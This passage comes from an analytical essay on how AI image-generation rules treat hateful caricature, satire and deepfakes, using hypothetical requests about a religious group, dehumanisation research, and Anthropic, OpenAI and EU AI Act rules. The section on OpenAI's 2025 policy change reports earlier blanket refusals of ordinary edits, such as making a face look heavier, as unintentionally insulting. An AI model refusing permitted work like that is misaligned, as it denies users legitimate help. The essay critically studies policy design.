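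Readers had found the two unflattering versions about equally negative, so this is weak evidence that animal imagery has a more lasting effect than other insults. It is weak because the main statistical test compared the animal version with the two human versions together, one of which was complimentary. The unflattering human version was also mild, describing the beggars as stubborn and irrational but not as wicked.

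### Villains who are fully human

Propagandists often give their targets traits that only humans can have, such as wickedness, and this is central to Over's criticism of the whole field. The usual theory holds that people harm others more easily once they see them as less than human. Yet Nazi writers called Jews swindlers, traitors and schemers as well as parasites and weeds, sometimes within one article. On Over's account, these human traits may put people at greater risk, because cunning makes a group look dangerous and guilt makes it look deserving of punishment. Animal insults are effective because they convey several ideas at once. "Louse", for example, suggests threat, contamination and low status.

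Vaes, Paladino and Haslam (2021), in *Seven Clarifications on the Psychology of Dehumanization*, replied that Over was attacking a straw man. They hold that dehumanising people means seeing them as lesser humans, which is a matter of degree, so someone can be credited with cunning and still be dehumanised. They also argue that dehumanisation and dislike are only moderately correlated and predict different things. Giner-Sorolla, Burgmer and Demir (2021), in *Commentary on Over (2021)*, thought that Over had exaggerated the challenges but raised questions the field needed. *A Process Account of Dehumanization* (2026) defends the concept but accepts that trait ratings can mislead, since people also credit children with fewer of the "human" traits.

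Landry, Orr and Mere (2022), in *Dehumanization and mass violence*, looked for evidence in 140 pieces of Nazi propaganda from 1927 to 1945. In passages about Jews, they counted words for *agency*, such as planning and thinking, and words for *experience*, such as hurting and enjoying. They then fitted this equation to the monthly figures:

y = b₀ + b₁t + b₂E + b₃s + e

Here y is how common the words were in month t, b₀ is the starting level, and b₁ is the trend before July 1941, when Landry and colleagues say the Holocaust began. E is 0 before that month and 1 from then on, so b₂ is the sudden change at that point. The number of months since then is s, b₃ is the change in the trend, and e is random variation.

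In propaganda about Jews, words for experience became rarer in the years before the Holocaust (b₁ = −0.004 a month, 95% confidence interval −0.008 to −0.001). Words for agency jumped when it began (b₂ = 0.47, interval 0.02 to 0.91), and words such as "plans", "evil" and "sadistic" became more frequent. Landry and colleagues suggest that propagandists first denied that Jews could feel and later demonised them as capable planners with a subhuman morality.

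The decline in words for experience is the more convincing result, because the same words became more common in passages about other subjects. The jump in words for agency is less convincing because it was almost as large in those passages (0.45). Only 58 of the 210 months had enough text to analyse, and one person chose the passages. Landry and colleagues call their results suggestive, which seems right.

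Whatever the word counts show, the propaganda plainly contains both vermin and villains, so a content rule can use vermin as a warning sign of a hostile picture but not as the definition of one. Suppose Request A instead showed an elder of G, drawn as an ordinary man with a thin smile, tipping poison into the village well. A rule about animals and vermin would no longer apply, yet the picture is at least as hostile. It may be worse, since it gives viewers something to avenge, and *The (moral) language of hate* lists revenge and a sense of victimhood among the themes that can build support for violence. The same rule would also catch the Gadsden rattlesnake.

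### Jokes as permission

Hostile pictures are often meant to be funny, and *Social Consequences of Disparagement Humor* (Ford and Ferguson, 2004) sets out a separate theory of what hostile jokes do, called *prejudiced norm theory*. According to the theory, prejudiced people usually hide their views because they fear criticism. A joke at a group's expense signals that the people present don't take discrimination against that group very seriously. Listeners who already dislike the group are the most likely to go along with the joke. It doesn't create their dislike, but afterwards they feel safer showing it and freer to act on it.

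Newswise's *Sexist humor no laughing matter, researcher says* summarises two experiments in which Thomas Ford and three graduate students tested the theory. In one, men read sexist jokes, sexist statements that weren't jokes, or harmless jokes, then said how much they would donate to a women's organisation. Men with strongly sexist attitudes offered less after the sexist jokes, but not after the sexist statements. In the other, men watched comedy clips and then divided budget cuts among student organisations. After sexist clips, the more sexist men made larger cuts to the women's organisation.

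Ford adds in The Conversation's *Q: Why did the woman cross the road?* that men high in *hostile sexism*, or antagonism towards women, became more tolerant of gender harassment. The effect in these studies occurred mainly among men who already held such attitudes.

The effect of hostile jokes also depends on the target. In later experiments, Ford and colleagues found that jokes about Muslims promoted discrimination against Muslims, but jokes about racists did not promote discrimination against racists. The theory can explain this difference, because most people already feel free to be rude about racists, so a joke has no restraint to remove. Jokes are more likely to promote discrimination against a group that many people dislike but feel they shouldn't mistreat.

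Other researchers, including Tendayi Viki and Manuela Thomae, who also studied sexist jokes, have found similar results. But these studies are variations on the original experiments, and exact repetitions would be a stricter test. Much of the work comes from Ford's group, and it mostly measures what people say or allocate within minutes of hearing the joke. We would learn more from a large repeat of the donation experiment, with the analysis registered in advance, than from another variation.

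If the theory is right, a funny picture of the rats in Request A could do more harm than a serious one. The number of pictures might matter too. In Kaddaoui's *Slopaganda Turns Stereotypes into Content*, Vian Bakir, a professor of journalism and political communication, warns that fake accounts can create "a false consensus" in which hostility looks widespread. One person with an image generator could make a fringe view seem common. Nobody seems to have tested this with overtly fictional pictures, but it follows from a theory about what people think others will tolerate.

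### From hostility to violence

Researchers can't ethically test whether a picture leads to an assault, so they use substitutes. The closest is an experiment that Albert Bandura and colleagues published in 1975. Participants acting as teachers gave stronger electric shocks to groups of students after hearing the experimenter describe them in dehumanising terms. The experiment measured aggression, not only opinion. But Enock and Over note that the dehumanised group was described as "an animalistic rotten bunch" and the comparison group as perceptive and understanding. The kind words may have reduced the shocks, or "rotten" may have caused the effect that the researchers attributed to "animalistic".

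Goff and colleagues counted ape-related words in newspaper coverage of 153 Philadelphia murder cases from 1979 to 1999 in which the defendant could have received the death penalty. Coverage of Black defendants whom juries sentenced to death contained an average of 12.69 such words, compared with 6.22 for those who were spared. The difference remained after the researchers controlled for the severity of the crime, the amount of coverage and several other factors.

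This is a striking correlation with a very grave outcome, but the coverage may have reflected the facts that moved the jurors without influencing them. The list of words included "brute", "hunt", "prey" and "savage", which a reporter might well use about an especially vicious killing, and no severity score captures everything that horrifies a jury. Only 15 of the defendants were white, too few to show whether the pattern was specific to Black defendants.

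Genocides are the usual reason people worry about vermin imagery, but they are the hardest cases to learn from. Kteily and colleagues quote a Rwandan radio broadcast from 1993: "You have to kill the Tutsis, they're cockroaches." The broadcast combines an insult with an instruction to kill, so we can't tell from it how much the insult added. A history of atrocities also can't show how often vermin cartoons circulate without any violence following. A link between such imagery and violence is plausible enough to take seriously, particularly where violence has already begun, but nobody has measured how much a picture contributes.

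Pictures may also encourage harm in more than one way. Over cites research by Tage Rai and colleagues in which people who denied that sweatshop workers could feel love or pain were more willing to accept sweatshop labour, but thinking about a target's mind increased violence that people saw as morally justified. A picture of G as cattle might make exploitation easier to accept, while one of the elder at the well might encourage revenge.

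### The people in the picture

A hostile picture can also harm the people it depicts, even if it doesn't affect anyone else who sees it. Bernice King's reply to the Obama video addressed the insult itself, not its possible effect on other viewers. Over, who doubts much of the theory of dehumanisation, agrees that animal insults can humiliate and threaten their targets.

Vaes and colleagues cite evidence that members of minorities often know when others see them as less than human, and that this affects them in ways that go beyond feeling disliked. They may, for example, dehumanise the other side in return. In related work, ostracised people came to see themselves as less human.

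Targets may also withdraw from public life. Giovana Fleck, a journalist whom Kaddaoui interviewed, says of AI-generated abuse, "It is easy to miss the groups that go silent". Fleck's main example is sexual deepfakes of women, which are realistic and aimed at particular people, so a cartoon of rats in a granary may silence people less. But a picture doesn't have to be realistic to cause fear. A member of G who finds Request A on a page urging G's removal learns that somebody wants them gone. Researchers have mostly asked people how they think others see them in general, so it is unknown how much one more picture adds to that fear.

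## What honesty rules catch and what they let through

The picture of rats in Request A could frighten a member of G, or make a bigot feel less alone, without misleading anyone. It would be convenient if honesty rules covered it, because almost everyone agrees that an assistant shouldn't lie, while people disagree a great deal about what is hateful. But "honesty" can refer to at least three things here: whether the assistant itself tells the truth, whether it helps users deceive other people, and whether a picture carries a mark showing that AI made it.

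### The assistant's own truthfulness

In January 2026, Anthropic published what it calls a constitution, which describes the character and conduct it wants its assistant Claude to have. Its standard of honesty is strict enough to rule out even white lies, such as telling someone that you love a gift you dislike, according to passages that the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) quotes in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*.

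The standard is also narrow, because the constitution applies Claude's honesty norms only to *sincere assertions*, in which Claude tells someone in its own voice that something is true. These norms do not cover *performative assertions*, which both sides understand are not direct expressions of Claude's own views. A persuasive essay a user requests is performative, and so is a villain's speech in a play. In a related example that thezvi quotes, Claude can explain what a tarot card means without discussing whether tarot works. Questions about alternative medicine call for more care, which Anthropic attributes mainly to avoiding harm rather than to honesty.

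A drawing made to order is highly performative. Someone who asks for rats in G's robes doesn't conclude that the assistant believes G's members are rats. Similarly, a user who asks for a fake photograph of a church attack, as in Request E, knows that the attack didn't happen because they made it up. So the assistant can produce both pictures without lying to anyone it is talking to.

The constitution's honesty principles cover Claude's own honesty. They don't settle whether Claude should help with a task that involves deceiving or manipulating someone else. Claude should decide that by considering harm, so a research report on manipulation tactics may be acceptable, but helping someone manipulate another person into self-harm is not. Under the harm principles that thezvi quotes, Anthropic doesn't want Claude to produce artifacts that are "deceptive, harmful, or highly objectionable", or to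 help people trying to do so. Claude should therefore treat even the deception in Request E as a kind of harm.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the models behind ChatGPT should behave, achieves much the same result differently, by giving each instruction a level of authority. Nobody using the model can override a root-level rule, but truthfulness is a user-level default, which a user or developer can explicitly override. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the instruction must be explicit so that a change in the model's factual stance is visible to the person who asked for it. OpenAI later updated the Model Spec in December 2025 and August 2026, and the summaries in its *Model Release Notes* mention no change to this default.

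In one of the Model Spec's examples, a user who is writing a satirical article asks for invented government statistics. The model should supply them, because OpenAI holds that it isn't lying if the user has no reasonable expectation of truth. This test looks at the user and not at the readers. Someone could take the invented unemployment rate out of the satire and publish it as fact, and the model still wouldn't have lied. OpenAI leaves that problem to its usage policies, a separate set of rules about what people may do with the models. (Its ban on hateful content, by contrast, is a root-level rule in the Model Spec itself.)

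### Deceiving other people

Rules of the second kind concern the audience rather than the user. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* warns that the image generator's greater realism could allow more convincing deepfakes, including political or otherwise sensitive images of real people, places or events. Such images violate OpenAI's usage policies, and the company checks both the requests and the finished pictures for them. This rule should stop Request E, because viewers who took the photograph for real would believe that members of G had attacked a church.

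Even so, the wording doesn't clearly cover Request E if the attackers are invented people and the church doesn't exist. The picture would then use no real person's likeness, and it is uncertain whether it would show a "real event" or only appear to. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 avoid this problem with a broader ban on using its services to manipulate or deceive people. A fake photograph of an attack deceives people whether or not the church exists.

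Neither version applies to the rat picture, because it doesn't lead viewers to believe that a real event happened. The ban on manipulation might apply, depending on what "manipulate" means.

### Marking where a picture came from

Provenance marking is the third kind of rule. OpenAI uses two methods for its images. The first, C2PA metadata, is a signed record attached to the file, which a website can read to tell viewers that AI made the picture. It is named after the industry coalition that designed the standard. A screenshot of the picture doesn't include this record. The second, SynthID from Google DeepMind, hides a pattern in the pixels that people can't see but software can detect, so it can survive some copying and editing. OpenAI acknowledges that "there is no single solution to provenance".

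Marks like these help with the fake photograph, which depends on viewers thinking that a camera took it. They do very little about the drawing of rats. If the page urging G's removal put "AI-generated" in large letters across the corner of the drawing, the label would be true, but it would tell viewers only what tool the artist used. The drawing would still show rats in G's robes in the granary, and the page would still urge G's removal. The experiments on labels suggested that people who believe such a notice may be just as persuaded by the message.

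### The six requests

Here is how the six requests fare if an assistant has these three rules and no others.

| Request | Assistant's own truthfulness | Ban on deceiving others | Provenance marking |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: rats in G's religious dress | Allows it | Allows it | Marks it, with little benefit |
| B: head of government as a pig | Allows it | Allows it | Marks it, with little benefit |
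| C: cartoon mocking a doctrine | Allows it | Allows it | Marks it, with little benefit |
| D: museum panel with a 1930s poster | Allows it | Forbids it if a new poster would pass for an old one | Marks it, which helps |
| E: fake photograph of an attack | Allows it | Forbids it | Marks it, which helps |
| F: teasing cartoon by a member of G | Allows it | Allows it, unless the user is posing as a member | Marks it, with little benefit |

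Of the honesty rules, only the ban on deceiving others stops any of the six requests. It stops E, the photograph, but allows A, the storybook picture. Both requests have the same target and hostile purpose, so the different outcomes come from how realistic the pictures are. A propagandist who is refused the photograph could ask for the storybook version and get it.

In Request D, the museum deceives no one if it uploads a scan of a real poster and asks for help with the layout. But if it asks an image generator for "a 1930s propaganda poster", it will get a new picture in an old style, which visitors may mistake for a historical document. An honesty rule should forbid that, or at least require a caption saying that the poster is a reconstruction. Honesty rules could therefore hold up an educational exhibit about hatred while allowing overtly fictional images meant to promote it.

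The rules might also apply to Request F if the user doesn't belong to G but plans to publish the cartoon as self-mockery. Viewers would then believe something false about the artist, and they couldn't tell from the picture.

### What the European Union requires

The European Union has turned some of these ideas into law. Article 50 of its AI Act includes duties to mark and label AI-generated content. These duties became enforceable on 2 August 2026, according to the law firm Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026). In July, an amending regulation called the AI Omnibus postponed many of the Act's other requirements but left these duties intact, except that it gave generative systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to start adding machine-readable marks. That grace period has now ended (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026). Breaking the rules can cost a company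 up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

Providers, the companies that supply AI systems, must mark all the images their systems generate, including both the rats and the fake photograph, in a form that software can detect. Deployers, who use the systems professionally, must visibly disclose any *deep fake*. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains that someone who makes a deepfake and shares it on social media in a personal capacity is not a deployer. A private individual could therefore post the fake church attack without a visible label and not breach Article 50, though other laws might apply.

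Under the Act, a deep fake is an image, audio recording or video that AI has made or altered. It must resemble an existing person, thing, place or event, and it must also "falsely appear to a person to be authentic or truthful". The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), adopted in July, treat a subject as "existing" if it could plausibly exist. So Request E would count even if the church were invented, which answers the question OpenAI's wording left open.

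The same interpretation excludes scenes that defy nature and have no potential to mislead, such as elephants driving cars. The Commission's examples of things that are not deep fakes include a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower and a cheese advertisement in which mice argue in human language about the best cheese. The advertisement is a harmless but close parallel to Request A's robed rats in a granary. The two scenes are equally impossible, and the definition gives no reason to treat them differently.

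Children may be an exception. The Commission says that content may meet the definition even if it would fool only part of the foreseeable audience, such as children or people with little knowledge of AI. A very young child might believe that rats wear robes. But the definition concerns only that false belief, and it would be much worse for the child to learn to find the neighbours disgusting.

Article 50 requires deployers to disclose deep fakes even in *evidently* artistic, creative, satirical or fictional works, but lets them do so in a way that doesn't spoil the work. The European Commission reads "evidently" strictly, so a picture whose nature is unclear to its audience doesn't qualify for this lighter duty. One example that does is an altered image of a real politician in a scene that humorously criticises policies the politician supported. A photorealistic version of Request B might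 therefore need a discreet disclosure, while the vermin cartoon needs no visible disclosure.

Article 50 is meant to prevent deception, not to protect groups from contempt. The Commission says that a label doesn't affect whether content is legal under other rules, so if national law forbids the picture in Request A as incitement, the picture is still illegal when labeled. The European think tank interface, commenting on a draft of the guidelines, argued that disclosure alone doesn't sufficiently protect people from the risks of AI persuasion.

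### Whether a drawing can make a false claim about a group

So far "honesty" has covered only false beliefs about the pictured scene or its origin. A defender of honesty rules could reply that this is much too literal. Nobody thinks the scene in the granary happened, but whoever publishes the page is using the drawing to make a claim about G, perhaps that its members are multiplying and taking what other people have worked for. If that claim is false, the publisher is spreading a falsehood, and an assistant that draws the picture is helping.

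This reply has considerable merit. A fictional scene can carry a sincere message, as fables do, and the storybook style makes us expect less truth about the rats but not about G. On the propositional account of how pictures change feelings, viewers may form beliefs about the group. The reply works best for drawings that accuse. The previous section's drawing of an elder of G tipping poison into a well suggests a fairly definite crime, and people have killed Jews over that same accusation. An assistant could reasonably refuse to draw this because it spreads a false charge, however cartoonish the style. The same goes for animated videos that deny the Holocaust.

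The drawing of G as rats is harder to judge for honesty because it isn't clear what the artist is claiming. It might mean that G is growing, that G steals or that G is dirty, and the artist can deny having meant whichever one a critic disproves. Some of what it conveys, such as that G is disgusting, isn't a factual claim.

Generalisations about groups are also hard to check even when someone states them in words. The philosopher Sarah-Jane Leslie has pointed out that people accept "mosquitoes carry the West Nile virus" as true although about 99% of mosquitoes don't. We seem to accept generalisations of this form on the basis of very few cases when the trait is dangerous. So a few real thefts by members of G could persuade viewers that the drawing has a point, and a fact-checker would struggle to say what rate of theft would make the generalisation false.

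The larger difficulty is that this reading would also catch Requests B, C and F. Request B suggests that the head of government is greedy or corrupt. If the assistant may draw only what it can confirm, it must investigate the leader's finances before it draws a pig, and in practice this rule would most protect the leaders who hide their money best. Request C suggests that a doctrine is foolish and its clergy are hypocrites, which is what believers and critics disagree about. Even the affectionate Request F generalises. If the joke is that people in G are always late, that claim is false of every punctual member, and it is easier to state and disprove than anything in the drawing of the rats.

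A developer could limit the rule to *harmful* false generalisations about protected groups. That might well be a good rule, but the added words, which would separate A from F, describe a harm.

### Manipulation

Another version of the reply is that honest people avoid manipulating others as well as lying to them. A picture that makes people feel disgust by dressing rats in religious clothing seems manipulative even if it asserts nothing.

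Claude's constitution includes non-manipulation among its honesty principles and describes manipulation as trying to influence someone's beliefs or actions by illegitimate means that bypass their rational agency. Legitimate means include evidence, argument, and appeals to emotion that are accurate and relevant. On the associative account, learning from repeated pairings looks like a clear case of bypassing reason, because the viewer's feeling changes without anyone giving a reason for it.

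But the principle concerns Claude's own attempts to influence people. When a user wants help influencing someone else, Claude again decides by the harm principles in its constitution. According to a warning sign that thezvi quotes, Claude should be suspicious of itself if it is influencing someone in a way that it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing, or that the person would be upset to discover. This test fits a conversation better than a poster. The owner of the page urging G's removal would happily explain what the rats are for, and a sympathetic visitor wouldn't be upset to find out.

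Other rules do reach third parties. OpenAI's usage policies, for example, forbid people to use its services to manipulate others. Article 5 of the EU's AI Act sets a much higher threshold. It prohibits AI systems that use purposefully manipulative techniques, but only if these materially distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, and cause or are reasonably likely to cause significant harm. One cartoon would probably fall well short of that threshold, because there is only weak evidence that pictures people don't believe change their behaviour.

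If a developer nevertheless extended the constitution's definition to everyone who might see a picture, the pig at the trough could fall under it too, because it works by making the leader look gross rather than by making an argument. The phrase "accurate and relevant" is the best tool the honesty principles provide for separating the cases. Disgust at a politician who takes bribes is an appropriate response to something the politician did, while disgust at everyone who wears a certain robe isn't a response to anything they did.

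This seems right, but it is a moral judgment about what people deserve. Someone has to decide that belonging to G is no reason for disgust before they can call the picture an inaccurate appeal to emotion. An assistant that has already decided this could refuse to draw a religious group as vermin on that ground alone. Calling the picture manipulative helps describe how it works, but doesn't explain why it is objectionable.

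### Jokes as cover, and ways of seeing

Two philosophers have done more than the rule-writers to explain what pictures like these convey. In *Dogwhistles and Figleaves* (2024), Jennifer Saul discusses *figleaves*, remarks or other devices that provide cover for something people would otherwise recognise as racist. Examples include "I'm not a racist, but" and Donald Trump's addition of "And some, I assume, are good people" after describing Mexican immigrants as criminals and rapists in 2015. "It's only a joke" can also provide cover. Saul argues that figleaves work because many people sincerely reject racism but have a narrow idea of what it is, so a little cover can reassure them. Over time, this reassurance shifts what people are willing to say and accept, which fits the research on hostile jokes as permission.

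An overtly fictional style may work as a figleaf. Anyone who objects to the rats can be told that it's a cartoon and that nobody thinks it's real. A truthful "AI-generated" label might even add to the cover by suggesting that a machine came up with the picture and nobody quite meant it, though no one appears to have tested this. If the style and label do provide cover, propagandists would gladly follow a rule that requires only honesty about a picture's fictional or artificial origin.

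Sometimes the figleaf is itself a lie, as when a user says a picture is for a satirical magazine but it is really for a recruitment page. An honesty rule can catch that lie if the assistant detects it. But in Request A, the user states the purpose openly, so removing the figleaf would expose hostility that the user never hid.

Elisabeth Camp's work on slurs, metaphor and fiction explains why it is so hard to answer such a picture by calling it false. Camp uses *perspective* to mean a disposition to notice some features of a subject more than others, treat some as explaining the rest, and find certain feelings fitting. A perspective isn't a claim, so people can pass it on without asserting anything. On Camp's account, a slur signals commitment to a derogatory perspective on a group, and replying "that's false" doesn't dispel that perspective. Fiction can lead readers to try on a perspective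 they don't hold, and some of it may stay with them afterward.

On this account, the drawing in Request A invites viewers to see G as an infestation, so that a family moving in next door looks like the first sign of a swarm and a shared meal looks like lost grain. This perspective is misleading even if every fact about the family is right, because it makes trivial or rare features seem central. Reports of "immigrant crime" can mislead in the same way when each report is true. If honesty includes not distorting what people pay attention to, then A is dishonest.

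This is the most convincing form of the broad reading, but also the hardest to use as a rule. Caricature works by making one feature central. People who see a leader drawn as a pig at the trough are encouraged to see greed in everything the leader does, including what the leader does well. A cartoon of a doctrine leaves out whatever is wise or consoling in it. An assistant that refused to pass on distorted perspectives would have to refuse nearly all political cartoons or decide which distortions are fair.

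### Whether falsehood is what is wrong with Request A

Suppose the page instead cites an accurate statistic showing that members of G are convicted of theft slightly more often than other people, and the picture is correctly labeled as AI-generated. The page now contains less falsehood, but the drawing is still about as hostile, and about as threatening to a member of G who comes across it. If anything, the statistic makes it worse by giving the drawing of rats some respectability. So most of what is wrong with the picture is something other than falsehood.

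The broad reading of honesty gives an assistant a reason to refuse cartoons that make definite false accusations, to ask for a caption on an imitation historical poster, and to be wary of users who lie about who they are or what a picture is for. But it either doesn't apply to vermin in religious dress or also applies to the pig, unless someone adds a premise about which people it is wrong to present as disgusting. Honesty rules therefore miss most of the harm in Request A, and a developer needs a harm rule to justify refusing the request.

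## What developers' rules say about satire, caricature and dehumanising images

OpenAI and Anthropic both have harm rules that could justify refusing Request A, but only OpenAI's mention dehumanisation. Neither company explains in its published rules how to tell a hateful caricature of a group from a satirical one.

Usage policies bind customers, while documents such as OpenAI's Model Spec guide the model's replies, and the two don't always match. Someone can therefore publish a picture without clearly breaking the usage policy, even though the model should have declined to draw it.

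ChatGPT makes pictures itself, while Claude mainly writes text and code. Claude can draw in a limited way by writing the code for a vector drawing (a file that describes a picture as shapes and colours). It can also write a detailed prompt for someone to paste into another company's image generator. Anthropic's policy covers anyone who submits inputs to its products, so it applies whether a user asks Claude to draw rats in G's robes or to write a prompt for that image. Google, xAI, Meta and Midjourney have their own rules, which may well set different limits.

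### OpenAI's ban on hateful content

OpenAI's Model Spec of 27 October 2025 forbids hateful content that targets people for protected traits, such as race, religion, gender, sexual orientation and disability. The ban includes slurs, insults and "any language that demeans or dehumanizes". Because this is a root-level rule, a company that built a comedy app on OpenAI's models couldn't switch it off for its customers.

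The word "demeans" is useful because a rule against dehumanising pictures alone might miss the earlier drawing of an elder of G poisoning a well, which plainly demeans G even though the elder is fully human. But the Spec defines neither word, and "demeans" could also cover much ordinary teasing.

OpenAI's rule against hateful content probably covers images as well as text. The rule gives demeaning language as one example of such content, and elsewhere the Spec defines the content of a message as including images. OpenAI's documents on image generation also treat hateful imagery as a violation. Still, the word "language" might suggest that the rule is only about text, especially since a neighbouring rule on erotica and gore explicitly lists text, audio and visual content and the hate rule has no such list. Adding "or image" after "language" would remove the ambiguity.

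The ban has an exception for critical, analytical and educational contexts, as long as the result doesn't endorse or legitimise the hatred. In one of the Spec's examples, a user asks for a piece of extremist propaganda that calls an ethnic group "parasites", with an explanation of why it is harmful. The approved reply quotes an antisemitic leaflet from the 1930s, identifies it as propaganda and explains how it dehumanises people. The rejected reply gives the same quotation and adds only that it was a common slogan at the time. The replies differ only in the context they give the quotation, and context is harder to preserve with a picture because anyone can crop off a caption.

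OpenAI is much more permissive about insults to individuals. The assistant shouldn't be gratuitously abusive by default, but a user can explicitly ask it to be. In the Spec's example, a short, balding computer science professor asks for a roast, and the assistant jokes about a hairline "receding faster than a calculus student's will to live". Insults to individuals must still comply with the ban on hateful content, and OpenAI's title for the example describes the roast as using non-protected characteristics.

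In other OpenAI examples, the assistant shouldn't write "no white people" in a roommate advertisement or list reasons for putting Christians in camps. The ban therefore protects traits, including those of majorities, and not only historically persecuted groups. But the assistant should write a roommate advertisement that excludes parents, so the "etc." doesn't cover every group someone might want to exclude.

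A separate root-level rule forbids content designed to manipulate the political views of particular people or demographic groups. In Request A, this rule would protect the people who see the picture, not the people it depicts. A user who wanted the rats to frighten pensioners in one city would break the rule, but a user who wanted them for everybody would not, because OpenAI allows political persuasion aimed at a broad audience.

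The ban on hateful content predates the October text and was already in the February 2025 version. Zvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* listed it among the "platform" rules, then the name for the top level, which OpenAI renamed "root" that September. The December 2025 and August 2026 updates dealt mostly with teenagers and with how the assistant handles false premises. OpenAI mentioned no change to the hate rule in its summaries of either update, though both included small unlisted edits, so the October wording is probably still close to what applies in December 2026. OpenAI also warns that its models don't yet fully follow the Spec and that the public version may leave out some details.

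OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), which took effect on 20 November, forbid threats, intimidation, harassment, defamation and violence, "including hate-based violence", but they don't ban hateful content in general. The phrase about hate was already in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025). Publishing a cartoon of rats is not an act of violence, so it would break these policies only if it counted as something else they forbid, such as harassment or intimidation. It plausibly would on a page urging G's removal, but the policies don't define either term.

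### How OpenAI loosened its image rules

OpenAI launched a new image generator in ChatGPT on 25 March 2025, with noticeably looser rules than those for the earlier DALL·E models. A month before the launch, OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) had committed the company to "intellectual freedom" without arbitrary restrictions, and to guardrails against real harm.

The clearest change was in the rules on public figures. OpenAI had tried to stop DALL·E from drawing any of them, but the new GPT-4o image generator would draw those who were adults. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) listed satirical and political speech among the benefits. Public figures could opt out of being depicted.

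The opt-out list meant OpenAI didn't have to decide who is important enough to need protection. But it also lets a head of government veto the cartoon in Request B, which no newspaper would agree to. The politicians who most dislike mockery seem the most likely to opt out. If satire is one reason for allowing pictures of public figures, it is odd to give serving leaders a veto over them.

OpenAI also began to allow hateful symbols, such as swastikas, in critical, educational or otherwise neutral contexts, as long as users didn't clearly praise or endorse extremist agendas. According to TechCrunch's *OpenAI peels back ChatGPT's safeguards around image creation*, the company had previously rejected prompts for hateful symbols, public figures and racial features as too controversial or harmful.

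OpenAI generally allowed violent scenes in artistic, creative or fictional contexts, while trying to prevent photorealistic graphic violence in some cases. This makes sense for gore, because a cartoon wound is less distressing than one that looks real. Applied to hatred, the same principle would treat the storybook style in Request A as making the image less harmful, when it may make the rats more palatable and easier to share. OpenAI didn't extend the principle to hateful imagery, but it also didn't state that a fictional style is no excuse there, which would have been useful.

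The addendum is less clear about caricature. One of its tests checked whether the model changed people's race against the user's wishes. A sample prompt was "A stereotypical Indian person", and the model did well if it drew what the prompt implied. The test measured accuracy, not mockery, but it suggests that OpenAI doesn't regard a request for a stereotype as hateful in itself.

OpenAI acknowledged that bullying can be hard to distinguish from self-deprecating humour. It was more permissive in such cases than it had been with DALL·E, but took extra care with users who may be under 18. It also admitted that people could use the generator to harass someone in ways that only the victim would recognise.

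### Jang's explanation

Two days after the launch, Joanne Jang, who led work on model behaviour at OpenAI, explained the new approach in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* (2025). Jang described a move away from "blanket refusals in sensitive areas" towards narrower rules aimed at preventing real-world harm. Jang also wrote that AI company employees "should not be the arbiters" of what people may create, and the programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2025) singled out this point for agreement.

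When a request seemed offensive, Jang and colleagues tried to ask whether their discomfort came from personal opinions or from potential real-world harm. The model had previously refused requests such as "make this person's eyes look more Asian" and "make this person heavier". Jang argued that these refusals unintentionally implied that looking Asian or being heavy was somehow offensive.

This is a good argument about those two requests, but someone who wanted to mock East Asian people could request the first edit in exactly the same words for a photograph of a rival. A rule based only on the wording of a request will either insult the innocent user or help the malicious one. Jang's approach therefore depends on knowing something about the picture's purpose or on judging the finished result.

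On hate symbols, Jang weighed the swastika's painful history against its genuine educational and cultural uses. A complete ban could prevent meaningful conversations, so OpenAI was working on better technical methods for identifying harmful misuse. Swastikas are recognisable, but an insulting drawing of a group can take any form, which makes it harder to describe in a rule and probably harder to detect.

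Jang's test gives a less certain answer for Request A than the Model Spec does. Evidence on such pictures is limited, so an employee who wanted proof that this drawing would hurt someone couldn't get it. The ban on hateful content doesn't require that proof. The test and the ban are compatible if OpenAI applies the ban first and uses the test for requests that the ban doesn't clearly cover, which seems to be roughly what the company intends.

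OpenAI's later system cards (the safety documents it publishes with new models) leave some doubt about this. The *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (April 2026) describes a shift from matching pictures against a list of categories to a "more outcome-based evaluation of real harmful-output risk", and OpenAI repeated the point in September for Images 2.5. This describes how OpenAI evaluates its safeguards, and the wording of the rules may not have changed. But the two methods could give different results for a picture like the one in Request A, because it fits the category of dehumanising imagery very well and its outcome is nearly impossible to measure.

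Jang presented the new rules as the result of humility and experience. The Decoder, a German AI news site, suspected that competition and politics had also played a part. At the time, xAI's Grok 3 placed almost no restrictions on images, and tolerance for hate speech was growing in American public life. A company can sincerely conclude that its rules are too strict and also be influenced by a competitor's looser ones.

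### Anthropic's policy

The current version of Anthropic's *Usage Policy* took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas, a service that archives companies' terms. Anthropic forbids people to use its products to incite, facilitate or promote "hateful behavior". It also forbids them to discriminate or promote discrimination based on protected attributes, including race, ethnicity, religion, national origin, gender, sexual orientation, caste and disability. OpenAI's Spec doesn't list caste, ethnicity or national origin by name.

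OpenAI's rule covers content that demeans a protected group, whereas Anthropic's is mainly about conduct. Anthropic's policy prohibits promoting hateful or discriminatory behaviour and doesn't mention demeaning or dehumanising language. Someone could reasonably argue that publishing vermin cartoons about a religious group is hateful behaviour, so drawing one facilitates it. But Anthropic doesn't define hateful or discriminatory behaviour, so a narrower reading is also possible.

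Anthropic's policy mentions satire once, in its ban on impersonation that misleads people. The ban doesn't apply to "clearly disclosed parody, satire, or fiction". This exception makes sense because clearly disclosed parody doesn't deceive anyone. But it doesn't protect a cartoon that people might object to for another reason, such as cruelty.

One of Anthropic's rules forbids using its products to shame, humiliate or bully individuals, with no exception for politicians or other public figures. Read literally, the rule covers a large share of political cartoons, since much of their purpose is to humiliate the powerful. Anthropic probably doesn't intend this, and could make that clear by adding a sentence that exempts criticism of public figures.

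A third rule forbids creating or spreading conspiratorial narratives "meant to target a specific group, individual, or entity". This covers the elder at the well better than a ban on vermin imagery would, because the drawing depicts G as plotting in secret. The rule applies regardless of style, so a cartoon version breaks it as much as a realistic one.

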